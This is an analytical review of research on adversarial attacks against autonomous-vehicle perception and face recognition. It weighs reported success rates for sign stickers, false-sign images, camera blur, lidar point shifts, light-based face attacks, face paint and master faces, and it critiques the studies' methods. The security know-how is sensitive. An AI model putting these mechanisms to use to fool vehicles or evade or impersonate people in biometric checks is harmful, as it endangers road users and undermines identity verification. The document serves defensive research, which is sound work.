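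The table combines the two versions of each attack, so every cell covers six runs. The second column gives the success rate that the original papers reported against models other than the one used to design the attack.

| Attack | Original papers | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, limit | Car 3, limit | Car 4, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
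| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both against car 2's stop-sign recognition, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the best published record, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars.

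Wang and colleagues mistakenly argue that individual results need no statistical test because the three runs always agreed. Three failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 63%. The total is much more convincing, since 84 runs across 28 combinations produced no successes.

They also estimate the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts every car the five candidate brands sold, including those from the brand they didn't test, so "at least" isn't justified. The outcome they measured was a symbol on a display, which is closer to what a driver sees than a detector's output is, but doesn't show whether any of these cars would have braked.

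### Cars that remember signs

In a second experiment, the researchers displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 retained the sign every time. Ordinary object tracking keeps an object for at most about three seconds after it disappears from view, but these cars seemed to store the sign's type and position until they had passed that position.

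To estimate what this does to an attack, Wang and colleagues divide the distance $d$ over which the car can detect the sign into $n$ segments. Let $f_i$ be the attack's success rate per frame in segment $i$, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the shortest time in which the system can store a sign. The car then has $d/(vt)$ opportunities to store it. The estimated chances of hiding a real sign and of planting a false one are

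$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

With five opportunities and a 50% chance of success at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a false-sign attack succeeds 97% of the time. The formula improves on a single average by letting the success rate vary with distance, but it still treats the opportunities as independent.

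The researchers then tested the three hiding attacks outdoors against the models they were designed to fool and applied the formula for speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour.

| Attack | Average success per frame | At its weakest distance | Estimated chance of hiding the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

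RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but that doesn't help the attacker if the car reads the sign at 8 metres. The formula can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against SIB's own target model, the version that plants false signs looked about a third as effective per frame as the version that hides real ones. When the formula includes memory, the estimated success rates are 88% for planting a false sign and 45% for hiding a real one.

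The formula also shows that the rooftop test was unusually hard for the attackers. Assume an attack hides the sign 90% of the time at every distance, and the system needs half a second to store the sign. Over 30 metres at 30 miles per hour, the car has about 4.5 opportunities to store it, and the attack succeeds 62% of the time. At 5 miles per hour, the car has about 27 opportunities, and the attack succeeds 6% of the time. The low speed was necessary for safety, but the same stickers might work better on a real road.

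Memory also can't be the main reason the attacks failed on the roof. All six attacks on Car 1 failed, even though it didn't remember stop signs for even 20 seconds. Car 2, which did remember them, was the only car that any attack fooled. Wang and colleagues call memory "one potential major factor", and the evidence supports little more than that. The simpler explanation is that patterns designed on public models mostly don't transfer to the models in these cars.

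### False signs

If it is hard to hide a real sign from a car and easy to make the car detect a false one, attackers should switch to false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, an attack that uses an image generator to produce pictures that a car detects as a sign and people mostly don't. On two commercial cars, the attack made the display show a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. The team moved each car away between runs to clear its memory.

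This result is far stronger than the 6.7% for hiding, and it fits the theory, but the two studies also used different attacks and cars. People can see the pictures, too. Of 121 people, 21% thought DiffSign's picture contained a real sign, and only 41% thought it was something they would be likely to see in daily life.

Ma and colleagues also tested how a simulated car would respond. DiffSign made it stop in all ten runs, while earlier false-sign attacks, including SIB, never did. The detector accepted SIB's false sign only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. SIB would still have scored highly under the memory formula, which counts one acceptance at any distance as a success. That may be right for a display, but a planner also needs time to act.

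It's unclear how much weight to give the claim that DiffSign would be 100% effective at system level even at night. Ma and colleagues infer this figure from the memory effect, and they ran their tests on commercial cars in sunshine. At night, the detector accepted the false stop sign in 47.8% of frames, mostly at closer range.

Many newer sign attacks are still tested only on the perception model. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) restrict the changes to the edge of a sign, where drivers are less likely to notice them, and report success rates of up to 90%. They printed the altered signs and photographed them from several distances and angles, but the target was a classifier. A high success rate against a classifier is weak evidence that the attack would fool a car that has 45 chances to read the sign.

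### Driving in a closed loop

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions determine what its sensors record next, so a small steering error can grow from frame to frame, or the system can detect and correct it. A test that uses a driving simulator isn't necessarily closed-loop. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used the simulator CARLA to produce pictures of trucks with patches on them and ran a detector on the pictures, but no vehicle drove in response to the detector's output.

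*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks in a closed loop, with the driving software controlling the car. It used three complete driving programs, called agents, from a public CARLA competition, without changing their code. The attacker knew the weights of each agent's vision model but nothing about the rest of its software, and could place one printed patch in the scene, designed either to stop the car or to steer it out of its lane.

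The stopping attack worked on all three agents. The steering attack made the vision models of two agents, TCP and NEAT, predict the wrong direction, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both agents compare the model's chosen direction with the direction to the next GPS point on the route, and use the GPS direction if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues turned these rules off, the attack pushed TCP out of its lane. NEAT still followed the road, probably because its controller smoothed out the error. For TCP, the GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

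A safety layer protects only against the errors it checks for, so the difference between stopping and steering makes sense. A rule that checks the car's direction can block a wrong turn, but it doesn't apply to a car that stands still. These agents date from 2021 and 2022 and rely on cameras without lidar, so the results are better evidence about the role of rules than about current vehicles. Wong and colleagues also switched off the simulator's lighting on the patch, which probably helped the attacker.

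Adding lidar doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The two agents in Sahu, Hazra and colleagues' *AD²* (2026), Transfuser and Interfuser, combine cameras with lidar. The attacks disturbed only the cameras, using blur like that which sound waves can cause by shaking a camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and small digital changes that make a detector see objects that aren't there. Only the digital changes are adversarial perturbations in the strict sense, since blur and interference are closer to sensor spoofing.

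The score in the table is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A perfect drive scores 100. The results shown are for interference at the highest of three strengths and false objects with the smaller of two budgets.

| Agent | Attack | No attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
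|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | Blur | 100 | 0.13 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| | False objects | 100 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 |
| | Interference | 100 | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser | Blur | 74.2 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| | False objects | 74.2 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| | Interference | 74.2 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Both agents drove very badly under constant blur. Transfuser still covered 65% of the route, but its penalties were equivalent to about 12 collisions with other vehicles. The agents drove this badly even with working lidar, so they must have depended heavily on their cameras. Blurring only every 11th frame, a little under twice a second, still reduced Transfuser's score to 36, the same score that two collisions with other vehicles would give.

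The other rows are too erratic to rank the attacks. Adding false objects to every fourth frame harmed Transfuser much more than adding them to every frame. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the interference tests, higher than without an attack, because it drove so cautiously in the undisturbed run that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues used a single route of 1,130 metres, and most scores are exact products of the penalty factors, as expected if each comes from a single run. With so few runs, chance encounters with other traffic can decide the score.

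Sahu and colleagues also trained a small network to detect the attacks by comparing overlapping cameras and successive frames. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, but it was trained and tested on the same three attacks, and the attackers didn't know about the detector. The researchers argue that an adaptive attack would require impractically precise sound or electromagnetic signals. Their argument is plausible for the blur and interference attacks, but it doesn't apply to the digital one.

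### The distance to the car ahead

OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that people use on public roads. Its main network uses camera images to find the lanes, estimate the distance to the car ahead and plan the controls. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the part of each recorded video frame that showed the car ahead. The table gives the average change in the estimated distance, in metres. A positive number means the car appears farther away than it is. CAP-Attack was designed for this kind of system, and Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

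| Attack | Defence | Car within 20 m | Car at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| FGSM | None | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| CAP-Attack | None | 29.6 | 6.8 |
| Auto-PGD | None | 34.5 | 8.5 |
| Auto-PGD | Median blurring | 25.6 | 2.2 |
| Auto-PGD | Random resizing and padding | 5.0 | −21.3 |
| Auto-PGD | Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Auto-PGD | Repair by an image generator | 5.0 | −3.8 |

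The strongest attack would make a car 15 metres ahead appear about 49 metres away, so a system that relied on the estimate might speed up when it should brake. The error is largest at close range, probably because a nearby car fills more of the image and gives the attacker more pixels to change.

Three of the defences cut the close-range error to between 5 and 6 metres, but random resizing makes a car 70 metres away seem about 49 metres away, which could cause needless braking. Repairing each image takes one to two seconds. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 13 to 27 metres in that time, so this defence isn't usable on the road in its current form.

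Adversarial training looks like the best defence. Chen and colleagues warn that it harms long-range distance estimates, citing an average error of −43 metres. That figure comes from the test with random noise, and the error at the same range stayed below 2 metres under the other three attacks. One outlier among four results is a reason to repeat the test, but it isn't evidence that adversarial training harms long-range estimates in general.

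Their stop-sign results need similar caution. Random noise reduced the detector's accuracy score to 70%, while Auto-PGD, normally one of the strongest attacks, left it at 95%. Either the two perturbations differed in size or Auto-PGD failed to find a strong one. The study also can't show whether OpenPilot would have hit anything, because all the driving footage was recorded. In a closed loop, where OpenPilot's outputs control the car, the first mistaken acceleration would have changed every later frame.

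### Laser scans

Lidar measures distance directly, so this error shouldn't arise, but a learned detector still has to find objects in the scan. Some detectors first group the measured points into small cubes, called voxels, and others into vertical columns, called pillars. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) compares two detectors of each kind under attacks that shift, add or remove points. The table gives the relative loss of accuracy in detecting cars on the nuScenes dataset.

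| Detector | Grouping | Points shifted | Points added | Points removed | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Voxels | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% | −0.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| PillarNeSt | Pillars | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% | 0.0% |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that pillar detectors are more robust than voxel detectors. This is true for shifted points, but voxel detectors are more robust to added ones. A developer choosing between them would need to know which change an attacker can actually make.

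Most of the white-box attacks reduced detection accuracy more for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than for cars. When the attack shifted lidar points, CenterPoint lost 86% of its accuracy on these vulnerable road users. Objects near the vehicle were no better protected against shifted points, although they have many more points. When a detector still found an object, it often got the heading wrong, which can lead the vehicle to mispredict the object's motion.

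Black-box attacks typically caused losses below 2.6% across both datasets, but these results come from a single attack method, which is not enough to support the paper's statement that the models are robust to black-box attacks. All of the attacks edited digital scans one at a time, without tracking, cameras or a planner, so the study doesn't measure how often they would succeed against a complete driving system.

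### Stripes and stereo cameras

Some failures don't fit neatly into the definition of an adversarial attack. A stereo system estimates depth with two cameras side by side. It finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far the point has shifted between them. With a focal length of $F$ pixels, a distance $B$ between the cameras and a shift of $s$ pixels, the depth is

$$Z = \frac{FB}{s}$$

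Suppose $F$ is 1,000 and $B$ is 0.2 metres. An object 20 metres away shifts by 10 pixels. If it has identical stripes 5 pixels apart, the system may match a stripe with its neighbour. It would then measure a shift of either 15 pixels, which puts the object at about 13 metres, or 5 pixels, which puts it at 40 metres.

Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the Florida announcement *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, though it was actually farther away. The announcement gives no success rates.

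A pattern projected by an attacker meets the definition of an adversarial input. But a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker, as the lead researcher, Sara Rampazzi, points out, and the danger to the driver behind is the same if the car brakes for no reason. The error can also occur in a conventional matching algorithm, which has no learned representation. Its cause is ambiguity in matching repeated patterns, so the team's defences change how the algorithms and models handle those patterns. Adding more striped pictures to the training data would not remove the ambiguity.

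### The patterned Toyota

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen helped cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drive it past a Flock surveillance camera for a demonstration at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes the aim as privacy. The camera still records the car, but its software may not register that a vehicle is there. Swearingen says the test worked and that his patterns defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he has tried.

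TechSpot reports no test of whether other cars still detect the Toyota. A pattern that defeats 11 different detectors might well defeat the one in the car behind. The owner would then have made the Toyota harder to detect for a system that is supposed to avoid hitting it, without intending to attack anyone's vehicle. So whether a pattern is an attack on a driving system can't depend only on what its maker intended.

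The danger is probably smaller than the demonstration suggests. In the rooftop tests, patterns made on public models seldom worked on commercial cars. Radar and lidar don't respond to paint colours as a camera does, though this doesn't help a car that has only cameras. A following car also has more time to detect the Toyota. A roadside camera may see it for a second or two, whereas a car that follows it for a minute records about 1,200 frames. If the frames were independent, even a pattern that worked in 99.9% of them would keep the Toyota undetected for the whole minute only about 30% of the time.

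However, the car behind can't store the Toyota's position once and rely on it, as it could with a stop sign, because the Toyota is moving. One detection in a minute would therefore be of little use. The car behind needs to detect the Toyota often enough to keep tracking it, especially in the seconds before it has to brake. Driving a car with camera-based emergency braking towards a soft dummy car, with and without the pattern, would be a much more informative test than another run past a Flock camera.

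### Has an attack caused a crash?

The research described here doesn't establish whether any crash on a public road has been attributed to an adversarial attack. The collisions it reports happened in simulators, and its tests with real cars took place under controlled conditions. For example, Ma and colleagues say a false speed limit could cause rear-end collisions, but what they observed on commercial cars was a wrong symbol on the display.

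The absence of a known case would be weak evidence of safety. Investigators would have to suspect an attack, recover the camera recordings from just before the crash, and show that the car would have behaved differently without the pattern. By then, an attacker could have removed a poster or switched off a projector. The Florida stripes add another difficulty, because investigators might identify exactly which pattern made the car brake and still not know whether anybody put it there on purpose.

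## Embedding attacks on face recognition

Face recognition systems have few checks after the encoder. In an autonomous vehicle, tracking, stored sign data and driving rules can still catch a misread stop sign before the car does anything wrong. A face recognition system usually just compares two embeddings and accepts the match if their similarity is above a threshold. A liveness check looks for a real person in front of the camera, so it doesn't stop a live attacker whose face produces the wrong embedding. Unless a human operator reviews the match, an attacker who controls the embedding can determine the decision.

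Face recognition systems also have to handle people who weren't in the encoder's training data. When someone enrols, the system stores an embedding of their face without retraining the encoder. The system's security therefore depends on how well the encoder separates the embeddings of people it wasn't trained on, including when one of them is trying to look like another.

### Training by angle

ArcFace and its relatives CosFace and AdaFace train an encoder to separate people by angle. They scale every embedding to length 1, so each face becomes a point on a sphere, usually in 512 dimensions. Each person in the training set has a learned centre on that sphere. For a photograph of person $y$, ArcFace minimises

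$$-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $\theta_y$ is the angle between the embedding and the right person's centre, $\theta_j$ is the angle to person $j$'s centre, and $s$ is a constant that sharpens the differences. The margin $m$ is usually 0.5 radians, or about 29°. A photograph 40° from its own centre counts as if it were 69° away, so training keeps pulling it in until its own centre is much closer than any other.

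After training, engineers discard the centres and compare faces by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The margin applied only to unaltered photographs of people in the training set, so it does not guarantee any separation for new people or altered photographs.

### False matches and missed matches

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommends an FMR of 0.001 or lower, according to *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022).

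FMR describes an impostor who makes no effort and just shows the camera his own face. In one-to-one verification, each try succeeds with a probability equal to the FMR. In a one-to-many search of $N$ people, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N$$

if the comparisons are independent. With an FMR of 0.001 and 1,000 people in the database, this is 63%. Reducing it to 1% requires an FMR of about 0.00001. Large searches therefore need stricter thresholds than phone locks, and this affects which attacks are easy.

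### How far an embedding has to turn

A similarity threshold of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of 72.5°. If the embedding of a man's new photograph is 50° from his stored template, he has to turn it by at least 22.5° to dodge recognition. A stranger whose embedding is 90° from the same template has to turn it by at least 17.5° to impersonate him. The table gives these angles for other thresholds, including those of the two surveillance designs described earlier (0.35 and 0.72).

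| Threshold | Angle | Turn needed to dodge | Turn needed to impersonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 78.5° | 28.5° | 11.5° |
| 0.30 | 72.5° | 22.5° | 17.5° |
| 0.35 | 69.5° | 19.5° | 20.5° |
| 0.50 | 60.0° | 10.0° | 30.0° |
| 0.72 | 43.9° | already rejected | 46.1° |

As long as the man still matches himself, the two turns add up to 40°, the difference between 90° and 50°. Moving the threshold lengthens one turn and shortens the other by the same amount. To make both attacks harder, either the embeddings of genuine photographs have to be closer together, which takes better cameras or a better encoder, or the embeddings have to turn less under attack. The label-free measures of impersonation described earlier don't include a threshold, so they can't show which attack a system is more exposed to.

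At a threshold of 0.30, impersonation needs a smaller turn of the embedding than dodging, but in most experiments it is the harder attack because the embedding has to turn towards one particular person's template. A dodger can turn the embedding in almost any direction. If an attack turns an embedding by an angle $\varphi$ in a direction unrelated to the template, the similarity changes from $\cos\alpha$ to $\cos\alpha\cos\varphi$, where $\alpha$ is the original angle between the embedding and the template. For a dodger starting at 50°, a turn of 62° in any such direction lowers the similarity to 0.30, but for an impersonator starting at 90°, the similarity stays at zero however far the embedding turns in such a direction.

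### Printed glasses and what the attacker knows

Sharif and colleagues made the best-known early attack in 2016 with printed eyeglass frames. To test Face++, a commercial system, they edited the glasses onto photographs. According to Biometric Update's *CMU researchers develop glasses that dupe facial recognition*, Face++ mistook the person pictured for someone else in every test.

Tests of complete systems are still rare. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers from 2016 to 2024. It lists 26 in which researchers photographed people under laboratory conditions and passed the pictures to a model or online service, and only four in which they tried the attack on a finished product, such as a phone's unlock screen.

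In *FACESEC* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues tested whether keeping a face recognition system's training data or architecture secret protects it from attack. They attacked five models with small changes to the whole image (PGD) and with simulated glasses, stickers and patterned face masks. The attacker knew the training data, the architecture, both or neither. The table gives the share of faces that two of the models failed to identify.

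| Model | Attack | Knows neither | Training data | Architecture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | PGD | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| | Glasses | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| | Stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| | Mask | 30% | 42% | 83% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | PGD | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% |
| | Glasses | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |
| | Stickers | 4% | 4% | 8% | 95% |
| | Mask | 26% | 36% | 54% | 99% |

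Tong and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters far more than the training data, but their experiment's design exaggerates the difference. Attackers who didn't know the training data used other photographs of the same 100 people, which are nearly as good as the originals. The target models all started from public, pre-trained encoders. If the attacker's substitute with the same architecture started from the same encoder, as the description suggests, then an attacker who knew the architecture also had most of the original weights. The result is probably better evidence about the danger of public encoders than about network designs.

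These models chose among 100 known people, whereas real face checks handle new people by testing whether the similarity between faces passes a threshold. In that setting, Tong and colleagues found that simulated glasses prevented a match for 79% of faces with one model and 54% with FaceNet, even when the attacker knew nothing about either model. They call such systems more vulnerable, which is right for glasses, stickers and masks, but PGD's success rate on FaceNet fell from 83% when the model chose among known people to 55% with a threshold. The figures count every failed match as a success for the attacker, including any that an ordinary mask would cause by hiding half the face.

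A single mask pattern shared by 20 people still fooled every model more than half the time, and FaceNet 91% of the time. Glasses worked much less well when 20 people shared a pattern, succeeding 2% to 8% of the time on the three ArcFace models. Training against rectangular patches, the leading defence of the time, failed against masks on four of the five models.

Keeping a face encoder secret offers less protection when anyone can buy access to it. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports impersonating chosen people with a success rate of over 93% against Amazon's face comparison service at its default threshold. The attack needed one batch of 100 face images, which the attacker could prepare in advance. The attack was digital, so it threatens services that accept uploaded photographs more directly than it threatens a camera at a gate.

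### Near-infrared cameras

Many access systems use near-infrared cameras, which work in the dark and are less sensitive to changes in lighting. Their images have one channel instead of three, so an attacker has fewer values to change, which could make these systems harder to fool. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif tested this with three people who wore printed glasses in front of a real camera. Across six models, 98.3% of dodging attempts and 77.8% of impersonation attempts succeeded.

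The 180 photographs behind both percentages are not independent trials, because they come in sets of ten that show the same person wearing the same glasses to fool the same model. Of the 18 combinations of person and model tested for impersonation, 12 succeeded in all ten photographs and two failed in all ten. The main figure is therefore closer to about 14 successes in 18 trials, from three volunteers in one room.

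The models also had no similarity threshold, so they always named the enrolled person most similar to the face in the picture. An impersonator only had to be more similar to the target than to anyone else enrolled, even if the similarity was too low to pass a threshold. A dodger succeeded if anyone else ranked higher, though a one-to-one check might still have accepted him as himself. Neither percentage therefore measures the success rate against a system with a threshold.

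Adversarial training reduced successful impersonation to 36.7% but left dodging at 96.7%, which fits the argument about direction. The attackers in these tests had full access to the models. When Cohen and Sharif tried the same glasses on a different model, dodging worked in up to 63% of pictures and impersonation in up to 37%. The rates were highest between closely related models. Glasses transferred between those models and the one unrelated design achieved dodging in at most 33% of pictures and never achieved impersonation.

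### Invisible light

*The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses infrared laser light, which a camera records but people can't see. The attack is similar to sensor spoofing, but its purpose is to change the embedding.

In the experiments, attackers could pass as someone in a large database far more easily than as a particular person. With DeepFace, one of the tested models, and a database of 1,000 people, each of the 15 attackers could pass as at least one person. When the attackers tried every laser setting against five chosen targets, fewer than 1% of attempts worked, and two of the targets were never impersonated. The light can shift an embedding only in certain directions. Somebody in a large database is likely to be in one of those directions, but a given account holder probably isn't.

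To do better, the team used copies of the database and the models to predict which attacker and which setting would work. As an example, they give a success rate of 80% within eight seconds. An outsider wouldn't normally have that database, so this figure applies mainly to attacks by insiders or on systems whose data has leaked.

A dodging attack must work in every frame, because a camera at a gate keeps taking pictures until it recognises someone, whereas impersonation needs only one successful frame. On average, only 18 of 190 laser settings hid an attacker's identity, so an attacker who tried them one after another would soon be recognised. Blinding the camera doesn't always help either, because gates at some public venues open only when the system detects a face and finds that it is not on a block list.

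*Omni-Angle Assault* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer variant that uses ultraviolet sources worn on the head. It reports substantially higher success rates than earlier attacks without access to the model, including from several camera angles. Both kinds of light weaken the assumption that a checkpoint guard would notice something odd about the person.

### Painted faces

The largest of these tests with real people had a different purpose, to help people avoid surveillance. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed patterns simple enough to paint on a face in five to ten minutes. The wearer would not need to know the face recognition model in advance. They painted 20 volunteers, took 1,120 photographs (including some without paint) and tested ten models.

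In simulation, where an image generator added the best pattern to photographs, the models' average accuracy at recognising two pictures of the same person fell to 26%. On real faces, accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 80.2%. A random pattern reduced it to 94.9%, so about a quarter of that drop came from having any paint on the face at all.

The models differed widely. One version of FaceNet recognised only 49% of pairs with the best pattern, while all three transformers stayed above 90%. Borsukiewicz and colleagues write that the pattern lost much of its effect on larger ResNet-type networks, but their figures don't show a trend with size. The smallest of the three networks was the hardest to fool, recognising 97% of pairs, and the medium one was the easiest, at 80%.

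The paint shifted the similarity scores towards the threshold, but often not far enough to cross it. The team chose each model's threshold to suit that day's photographs, which were well lit and not taken months or years apart. Several volunteers said they couldn't unlock their own phones with the paint on. The researchers suggest this is because phones use stricter thresholds, and they expect the paint to work better against searches of huge databases for the same reason. The earlier example is consistent with this, since if the paint turns the man's embedding by 15°, he still matches at a threshold of 0.30 but not at 0.50.

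A surveillance camera, like the camera in a car approaching a stop sign, usually takes several pictures of its target. If it recognised a painted face in 80% of pictures and the pictures were independent, the wearer would escape recognition in five pictures in a row about 0.03% of the time. The real chance is higher because successive pictures are alike, but escaping recognition in an average of 20% of pictures is still not much protection for somebody walking down a street full of cameras.

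### A competition between defences

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) describes a competition at a biometrics conference. Teams built face recognition systems that had to keep working on images the organisers had altered without access to those systems. The winning system used FaceNet and blurred each image slightly before encoding it, but 30.8% of attacks still succeeded.

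The competition probably provides little evidence about the best commercial products. Even without an attack, the winner had an equal error rate of 4.1%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it wrongly matched about one in 24 pairs of different people and missed about one in 24 pairs of the same person. Its false match rate at that threshold was far above the 0.1% that Frontex recommends. A more accurate encoder might have been more or less resistant to the attacks.

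Two of the four attacks were crude. One drew a grid of black lines over the face, and the other corrupted the most significant bits of each pixel value. Neither is an adversarial perturbation in the strict sense, because neither was optimised against a model and both visibly damage the image. They were still the most harmful attacks on the winning system, with success rates of 71% and 82%.

The organisers used those two attacks only for dodging, so the overall figures don't show that dodging is easier than impersonation. The other two attacks allow a fairer comparison. Against the winner, one succeeded in 41% of dodging attempts and 20% of impersonation attempts, and the other in 14% and 6%. Dodging succeeded more often against three of the four systems, and impersonation succeeded more often against the fourth, which barely worked on clean pictures.

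In a separate contest, teams competed to detect altered pictures. The winning detector missed only 0.2% of attacks but wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean pictures. A gate using this detector would stop about 350 of every 10,000 honest travellers. The attackers hadn't designed their pictures to avoid the detectors, so the 0.2% miss rate is probably optimistic.

### One face that matches many people

The attacks described so far hide or imitate a particular face. A master face instead matches many people at once, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the account holder. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reports that by 2021 researchers had generated nine face images that together matched 43.8% of the 5,749 people in LFW, a standard collection of photographs. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) suggests that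 such faces come from dense regions of the embedding space, where many people's embeddings lie close together.

Terhörst and colleagues tried existing master faces on six newer encoders, including ArcFace. At a false match rate of 0.001, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, no better than the faces of ordinary strangers. Earlier work had reported matches with 17% to 22% of people not used to create the faces. This is strong evidence that old master faces don't transfer to new encoders, but it doesn't show that the new encoders have no master faces of their own, because nobody had searched for any.

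For each of six encoders, *Pairwise Accuracy Is Not Security* (Nazari) searched for nine embeddings that together matched as many people in LFW as possible. The table gives the share of people matched with each of two face detection and alignment programs, MTCNN and RetinaFace, at a strict and a loose threshold, both chosen for a false match rate (FMR) of about 0.001.

| Encoder | MTCNN, strict | RetinaFace, loose | RetinaFace, strict |
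|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 47.2% | 24.6% | 0.23% |
| ArcFace | 45.7% | 21.4% | 0.45% |
| AdaFace, convolutional | 32.3% | 22.5% | 0.37% |
| AdaFace, transformer | 6.6% | 28.8% | 2.4% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA | 37.3% | 58.1% | 41.4% |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 24.2% | 34.8% | 25.6% |

On pairs of photographs, CosFace was right 99.65% of the time with MTCNN and 99.58% with RetinaFace. An engineer choosing by accuracy alone would slightly prefer the MTCNN version, even though nine embeddings match almost half the population in that version.

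It may seem impossible for a system to tell nearly all strangers apart and still have an embedding that matches hundreds of them, but the geometry allows it. Suppose that $N$ people all have the same similarity $c$ to one another. The point midway between them has a similarity to each person of

$$\sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{N}}$$

With $c=0.30$ and thousands of people, this is about 0.55. A threshold of 0.40 would reject every pair of strangers, yet the midpoint would match everybody. Nazari didn't establish why the alignment program matters so much. One possible reason is that faces cropped differently from those in training have embeddings that share a large component, which would raise $c$.

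The strict and loose thresholds differ because each part of the standard LFW test contains only 300 pairs of different people, so the measured false match rate can be 0 or 0.33% but nothing in between. Both of Nazari's thresholds were supposed to represent a rate of 0.1%, but the strict one has a measured rate of 0 and the loose one about 0.3%. Zero errors in 300 pairs is also compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. The 5,749 people in LFW can form 16.5 million pairs of different people, and using more of these pairs would make the measurement far more precise.

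For CosFace, the strict threshold raises the FNMR only from 0.80% to 0.83%, which Nazari treats as negligible and honest users would hardly notice. But it also reduces the maximum angle for a match from about 78° to 69°, so an attacker trying to avoid a match has to rotate their embedding about 9° less.

### Small groups

Nazari also found that one embedding could match any two, three or four randomly chosen people nearly every time, even with RetinaFace and the strict threshold. Nazari calls this a weakness of the models that only changing them can fix. This conclusion assumes that no embedding could match two people if the encoder separated people well.

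The formula shows that this assumption is wrong. If strangers are at exactly 90° to one another, so that $c=0$, the midpoint has a similarity of 0.71 to each of two people, 0.50 to each of four and 0.38 to each of seven. The strict threshold for CosFace is about 0.36, so even then one embedding could match seven people. Preventing one embedding from matching even two people would take a threshold above 0.71, which would reject the man whose photographs are 50° apart. Better training could help only by bringing photographs of the same person much closer together, so that such a high threshold became practical.

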